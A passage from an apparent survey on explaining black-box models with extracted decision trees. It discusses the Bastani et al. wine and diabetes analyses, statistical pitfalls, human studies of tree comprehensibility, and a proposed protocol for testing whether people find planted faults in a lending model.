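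A harder case is the wine dataset, where the task was to predict a wine's origin from 13 features. All ten random forests had F<sub>1</sub> scores of at least 0.961. Five of the neural networks scored at least 0.955 and the other five at most 0.741. Bastani and colleagues looked at the top three levels of each extracted tree and found "chlorides" in one of the ten trees from the forests and in none from the five high-scoring networks. Among the networks, its presence was almost perfectly correlated with poor performance.

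With only ten networks, this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose chlorides appeared in the trees of all five poor networks and in no others. If the five trees containing chlorides were random, the probability that they would be those of the poor networks is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. But any of the 13 features could have shown this pattern, and the probability that at least one would do so by chance is as high as 5%. If chlorides appeared in the trees of only four poor networks and in no others, that probability could be as high as 31%.

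Even a real association wouldn't show that chlorides cause the poor performance. Training may have failed for some other reason and left those networks relying on a weak feature. To find out, the analyst could train 50 new networks and check whether the pattern recurs, then train 50 more without chlorides as an input to see whether the poor performance disappears.

Bastani and colleagues also compared thresholds. "Alcohol" was at the root of 19 of the 20 trees, with thresholds from 750 to 1,000 for the good models and from 574 to 837 for the poor ones. The ranges overlap, so a threshold of 800 could belong to either group. These numbers can't be percentages of alcohol. The column may have the wrong label or an unusual unit, and an analyst should check this before interpreting the thresholds.

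### When the populations differ too

In their diabetes study, Bastani and colleagues compared forests for two healthcare providers, one with records of 578 patients and the other with records of 402. The trees used different diagnoses, and the records showed why:

| Diagnosis | Original provider | Other provider |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified high blood lipids (code 272.4) | 30% | 18% |
| Mixed high blood lipids (code 272.2) | 2% | 19% |
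| Impaired fasting glucose | 1% | 10% |

The two lipid codes together cover up to 32% of patients at one provider and 37% at the other. The patients may therefore have been quite similar, with doctors recording the same condition under different codes. A model that relied on code 272.4 would miss many of the other provider's patients.

Impaired fasting glucose appeared in the other provider's tree but never in a tree for the original provider. The original forest may still use it, because a feature's gain also depends on how common the feature is. Under the gain formula, a feature that 10% of patients have gets about nine times the gain of one that 1% have, even if both affect the output equally. A feature can therefore enter or leave a tree just because it has become more or less common.

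If the analyst runs both models on the same patients, as a joint surrogate tree does, any remaining differences come from the models and not their populations. Differences involving code 272.2 may still be hard to interpret, because the original forest was probably trained on only about eight patients with that code (2% of 404). Similarities are also informative. The pattern that the physician linked to missed doctor's visits appeared at both providers, so it was not specific to one set of records.

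### Telling a model difference from extraction noise

Two extractions from the same diabetes forest disagreed on a third of their nodes even with 20,000 samples, so single trees extracted from two models may differ even when the models don't. The analyst should extract several trees from each model and check whether trees from different models differ more than trees from the same model do.

*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) scores such differences using 20 runs per setting. Each feature in a tree gets a weight, which is the sum of 1/depth over the splits that test it. The similarity of two trees is the sum of each feature's smaller weight across the two trees, divided by the sum of the larger weights. The lender's two equivalent trees score 84% rather than 100%. Compared with the new model's three-split tree, one scores 54% and the other 63%. Without the 84% baseline,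 a reader couldn't tell how much of the gap comes from the arbitrary order of the splits.

The study separately measures how stable the predictions are by running all 20 models on the same 100 held-out cases. The stability of predictions matters more when the question is what the models do.

Small numbers of runs are a problem for feature counts too. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), which used 100 runs, warns that three are too few to tell whether one method's nodes are more stable than another's. Even ten are often too few. If a feature appears in seven of ten trees from one model and three of ten from another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. For eight against two, the chance is about 2%, before correcting for the number of features examined.

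Extracting 100 trees from one poor wine network would show reliably whether that network uses chlorides, but a claim about neural networks in general needs many separately trained networks. For two particular models, the analyst can settle most doubts by running both on a few hundred new inputs from the region in question and counting how often their outputs differ.

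## Testing whether people understood the model

Every method so far depends on people reaching the right conclusion from a tree, a list of rules or a drawing, and only a test with people can show whether they do. In the simplest test, people get an applicant's details and say which output the tree gives, which shows whether they read the tree correctly. In a harder test, they predict the output of the black-box model. In the test closest to an auditor's job, people get the tree without any hints, and the researchers count how many find a fault in the model.

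A person can read the lender's five-split tree correctly and still mispredict the model. Suppose a participant has to classify an applicant with a high income, no stable job, a guarantor and a previous default. She follows the tree correctly and answers "approve", but the model denies this applicant. A participant who ignored the tree and guessed that a default counts against people would have predicted the denial. A test with random applicants would rarely expose this problem, because only 0.8% of applicants are like this and ten random questions would include one about 8% of the time.

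People can also predict a model's decisions perfectly and still miss a fault. Suppose the lender's policy forbids loans to anyone with a previous default, but the model approves the 6% of applicants who have a default, a high income and a stable job. Someone with the full six-split tree could predict all of these approvals without noticing the problem, because the path to them tests only income and job. The fault would be easy to find by asking "Does the model ever approve someone with a default?", but an auditor has to think of that question without being prompted.

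### A test with 46 graduate students

In 2017, Bastani and colleagues tested their extracted trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students saw a tree and a rule list for the diabetes forest, in random order. The tree had 31 nodes. The rule list had nine lines, which a reader goes down until one applies. The researchers told the students to answer only from the structure of the tree or list, not from what they knew about diabetes, and to skip any question they couldn't answer in about two minutes.

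The test had five questions about the tree and five about the list. One was whether otherwise healthy patients above a certain age were at high risk, and another was which smokers a hospital should help to quit if it wanted to reduce diabetes. The researchers wrote the questions without reference to the tree or the list, then adapted them so that each version had a single correct answer.

The students did better with the tree overall (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the list. The paper singles out one question, which 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the list, or about 42 people against 30. It asked what else the reader would have to know about certain patients to determine their risk. In the rule list, these were patients aged 41 to 52 who take arthritis medication. The first three lines of the list are:

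1. Under 41: low risk.
2. Otherwise, on medication for moderate or severe pain: high risk.
3. Otherwise, on arthritis medication: low risk.

For these patients, only the pain medication matters, because the third line covers everyone the second doesn't. But the reader has to realize that the lines below, which mention cholesterol, smoking and blood pressure, can't apply. In a tree, the reader follows one path and skips the tests that don't apply. The questions may also explain part of the gap, since the two versions asked about different patients and conditions.

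Bastani and colleagues then checked whether the correct answers were also true of the black-box forest. For a question about a group's risk, they took the forest's most common output for generated patients in that group. For a question about quitting smoking, they used their formula for setting a feature to a new value within a group. All four answers they checked for the tree were true of the forest, compared with three of four for the rule list. A difference of one question is weak evidence that the tree is the better guide to the forest. The fifth question, which they left out, appears to be the one with the 26-point gap. It was about what information the tree or the list needs, so it has no counterpart for the forest, and the study's clearest result is therefore about how well people could read the tree or the list.

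The same students also answered three questions about a 15-node tree for the cart-pole policy and three about a short set of rules for it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the questions concerned the missing symmetries, which are real faults, but they described each symmetry and asked whether the tree had it. A correct answer shows that someone can confirm a suspected fault, which is easier than thinking to look for it.

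The statistical test accounts for differences between people, but the study used only one tree and one list for diabetes, so another pair might have given a different result. The study also doesn't show how well people understand larger trees. A reader can see all of a 31-node tree at once and check every leaf in a minute or two, but can't do that with the 353-node credit-risk tree or the 769-node Pong tree, and high fidelity often requires trees of that size. Following one path in such a tree would probably still be manageable, but finding every group for which a feature such as smoking matters would take far longer.

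### Tables, trees and rules

Another format may suit some purposes better than a tree, even though the rule list did poorly. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three formats on a credit-scoring problem. Business students who had never used any of the formats had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded how accurate, fast and confident the students were. The students did best with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry, as in the lender's table with one row per leaf.

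Yuan and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons in which different formats worked best. Trees worked better than tables when people had to apply an investment strategy, and structured if-then-else text worked better than trees or tables when they had to find the conditions for a given action. The best format seems to depend on the task, so an analyst who can show the same tree in more than one format probably should.

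### What slows readers of a tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied differences between trees instead of formats. They wrote 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. They chose animals so that all respondents would know the subject about equally well. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered everything and the other 17 did only the first task. The table covers the four tasks that had correct answers:

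| Task | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change for the animal to be in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The last task is the closest to finding a fault, and more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, even though the trees had at most 11 leaves and the question named the class to look at. Experts in data mining were right 89% of the time and students 64%, but the two groups did equally well at checking statements. A test with only simple reading questions could therefore make novices look as capable as experts.

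Question depth mattered most among the properties of the trees. It is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader has to reach to answer the question. In the lender's tree, a question about someone with a high income and a stable job has a depth of two, while one about someone with a high income, no stable job and a guarantor has a depth of four. When the number of leaves and branches per node stayed the same, greater question depth significantly increased the time to classify an animal in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, except in tasks that required reading more of the tree.

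When respondents instead rated how easy 11 whole trees were to understand, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone judging a whole tree has to take in all of its leaves, while someone looking up a single case follows one path. An analyst who wants readers to look up cases quickly should put the common ones near the root. If readers have to search the whole tree, reducing the number of leaves probably helps more.

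Negation slowed people down more than any of these properties and led to more mistakes. It is therefore worth rewriting a statement such as "the model does not approve applicants without a guarantor unless income is high" as "without a guarantor, approval requires a high income and a stable job", which also includes the missing job requirement.

### Which kinds of complexity matter

A tree can be large in several ways, and making it smaller in one way may make it larger in another. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared kinds of complexity in sets of rules that they wrote by hand. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't use what they already knew. The researchers ran six experiments, each with 150 people recruited online. Because many rushed through for the payment,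 the researchers kept only the 367 who passed the practice questions, then removed a few of those who had taken over five minutes on one question.

Participants predicted an output, checked a suggested output, or said whether a change to one input would make a difference to whether the suggestion was right. Lage and colleagues varied one kind of complexity at a time:

| What they varied | Range | Effect on response time |
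|---|---|---|
| Concepts defined by a combination of conditions | 1 to 5 | roughly 20 seconds in total |
| Length of the rules | 2 to 10 lines, 2 to 5 output terms | roughly 10 seconds in total |
| Appearances of each condition | 2 to 5 | at most a few seconds, not significant |

Lage and colleagues found that people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring combination had a name than when the rules wrote it out each time. They had expected names to make people faster. For the lender, the rules could use the term "backed applicant", defined as someone with a guarantor and no default. This makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to look up the definition. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may make the rules harder to scan and that highlighting could help.

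Repeated conditions hindered people only a little, which is encouraging for trees with duplicated subtrees. The result may not fully apply to them, because repeating a condition in a list isn't the same as repeating a branch, and people who answer one question at a time don't have to notice that two branches are copies.

None of the variations significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first, so those with harder rules apparently took longer instead of making more mistakes. The type of question did affect accuracy. People did worst on questions about changing an input, and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to predict an output. A rejected applicant would ask this kind of question. Testing only predictions leaves out the use of a tree that people find hardest.

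### Measuring a computer's effort instead

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most papers just count nodes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (March 2025) propose replacing human tests of an agent's policy with two measurements on a computer. The time the policy takes to choose an action represents the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

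Researchers trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks and Atari games. The policies were ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of features, linear formulas and small neural networks. The researchers rewrote them all as plain Python programs that do every calculation one at a time, because a computer can run a whole layer of a network in one operation, which would make the network look simpler than it is. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same simplicity score whatever their size, although people find large trees harder to understand than small ones.

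After the rewriting, trees were faster than neural networks, consistent with studies where people found trees easier than formulas. But a neural network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small network offered the best balance of reward and simplicity for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. None of the simple policies reached the target score in Seaquest, a game with 180 features.

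Using two measurements has some merit because they roughly match Piltaver and colleagues' finding that depth matters for a single case and the number of leaves matters for the whole tree. No human study could cover 40,000 policies, so measurements like these can help researchers choose which few to test on people.

Kohler and colleagues ran no new test with people, and the effort a computer needs to run a program differs from the effort a person needs to read it in ways that the human studies have already measured. Naming a recurring combination of conditions can make a program smaller, but it slowed Lage and colleagues' participants. Repeating a condition makes a program larger but hardly slowed them. Negation adds almost no work for a computer. Replacing "previous default" with "x4" saves bytes, but Piltaver and colleagues' respondents clearly preferred trees with meaningful names. *Comprehensibility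 of classification trees survey design validation*, an earlier paper on the design of their survey, calls measures based only on a model's complexity over-simplistic.

A more basic objection is that neither measurement depends on whether the reader learns anything true about the original model. The lender's five-split tree is smaller than the six-split tree and no slower, so it would score better, although it omits one of the tests for a default. Kohler and colleagues compare simplicity with reward, but the landing task in the 2026 pruning study showed that a policy can earn a high reward without behaving like the network it came from.

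### A test protocol

Some recent studies do test whether people can predict the model itself. The students who read language-model descriptions in 2025 predicted what the agents would do, and the coworkers of Gajcin and colleagues predicted a judge's decisions. People's ability to find a model's faults is much less well tested. The bail experiment came closest, because its law students had to decide whether to trust a faulty model when some of the explanations hid the fault. A better test would start with models whose faults the researchers already know.

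For the lender, they could prepare one sound model and three faulty ones:

| Planted fault | Applicants wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| Ignores job stability when income is high | 16.8% |
| Ignores defaults when there is a guarantor | 2.8% |
| Ignores defaults when there is a guarantor and income is high | 0.8% |

The sound model is needed to count false alarms, because a participant who reports everything as suspicious would find every fault. Each participant should see a given fault only once, and the order of models and tools should vary between participants, as it did in Piltaver and colleagues' survey, so that practice doesn't favour whichever comes last.

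The researchers should extract trees of several sizes from each model. The lender's trees are too small for this, but trees extracted from a realistic model could have 8, 32, 128 and 512 leaves. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check which trees contain each fault. Suppose a 32-leaf tree contains five of ten planted faults and readers find 80% of those, while a 512-leaf tree contains all ten but readers find only 30%. Readers then find four faults with the smaller tree and three with the larger one, so the smaller tree is more useful despite its lower fidelity.

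Participants should also be able to query the model, as the last fault in the table shows. The lender's five-split tree exactly matches the model with that fault and agrees with the sound model 99.2% of the time. Nobody can tell from the tree alone which model it came from, but a single query to the model can reveal it.

Participants should get the same amount of time with each tool, including the time to learn it. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people made up for harder rules by taking longer. With a fixed time limit, the difference in difficulty would show up in their answers instead. One group should be able to query the model but have no tree. If that group finds as many faults as the others, the tree hasn't helped people find faults.

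The session should begin with an open question, such as "What would you change before the lender uses this model?", because any question that mentions defaults gives the fault away. Predictions come afterwards. About half of the test cases should be random inputs and the other half inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, with separate scores for each half. For yes/no outputs, comparing each answer with both the tree and the model shows what went wrong:

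| Answer matches the tree | Answer matches the model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The participant read a faithful part of the tree correctly |
| yes | no | The participant read correctly, but the tree is wrong about the model |
| no | yes | The participant queried the model, used other knowledge or made a lucky mistake |
| no | no | The participant misread a faithful part of the tree |

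If people will have to apply what they learned without the tree in front of them, the researchers should test memory too. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, which compares two kinds of tree and a risk table, uses a memory test at the end and counts how many practice cases people need to reach a set standard.

The participants should be people who would do the job in practice, since novices and experts differed most on the hardest task. If one tool helps 40% of people find a fault and another helps 60%, a study needs about 95 people per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 40% and 70%, it needs about 40 per tool.

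Finally, participants should state how confident they are in each prediction, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Researchers can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 if given with 95% confidence and 0.36 if given with 60%. In a leaf with 80% fidelity, someone who relies on the tree alone should be about 80% confident, so the researchers should show the fidelity of each leaf and check whether people's confidence follows it.
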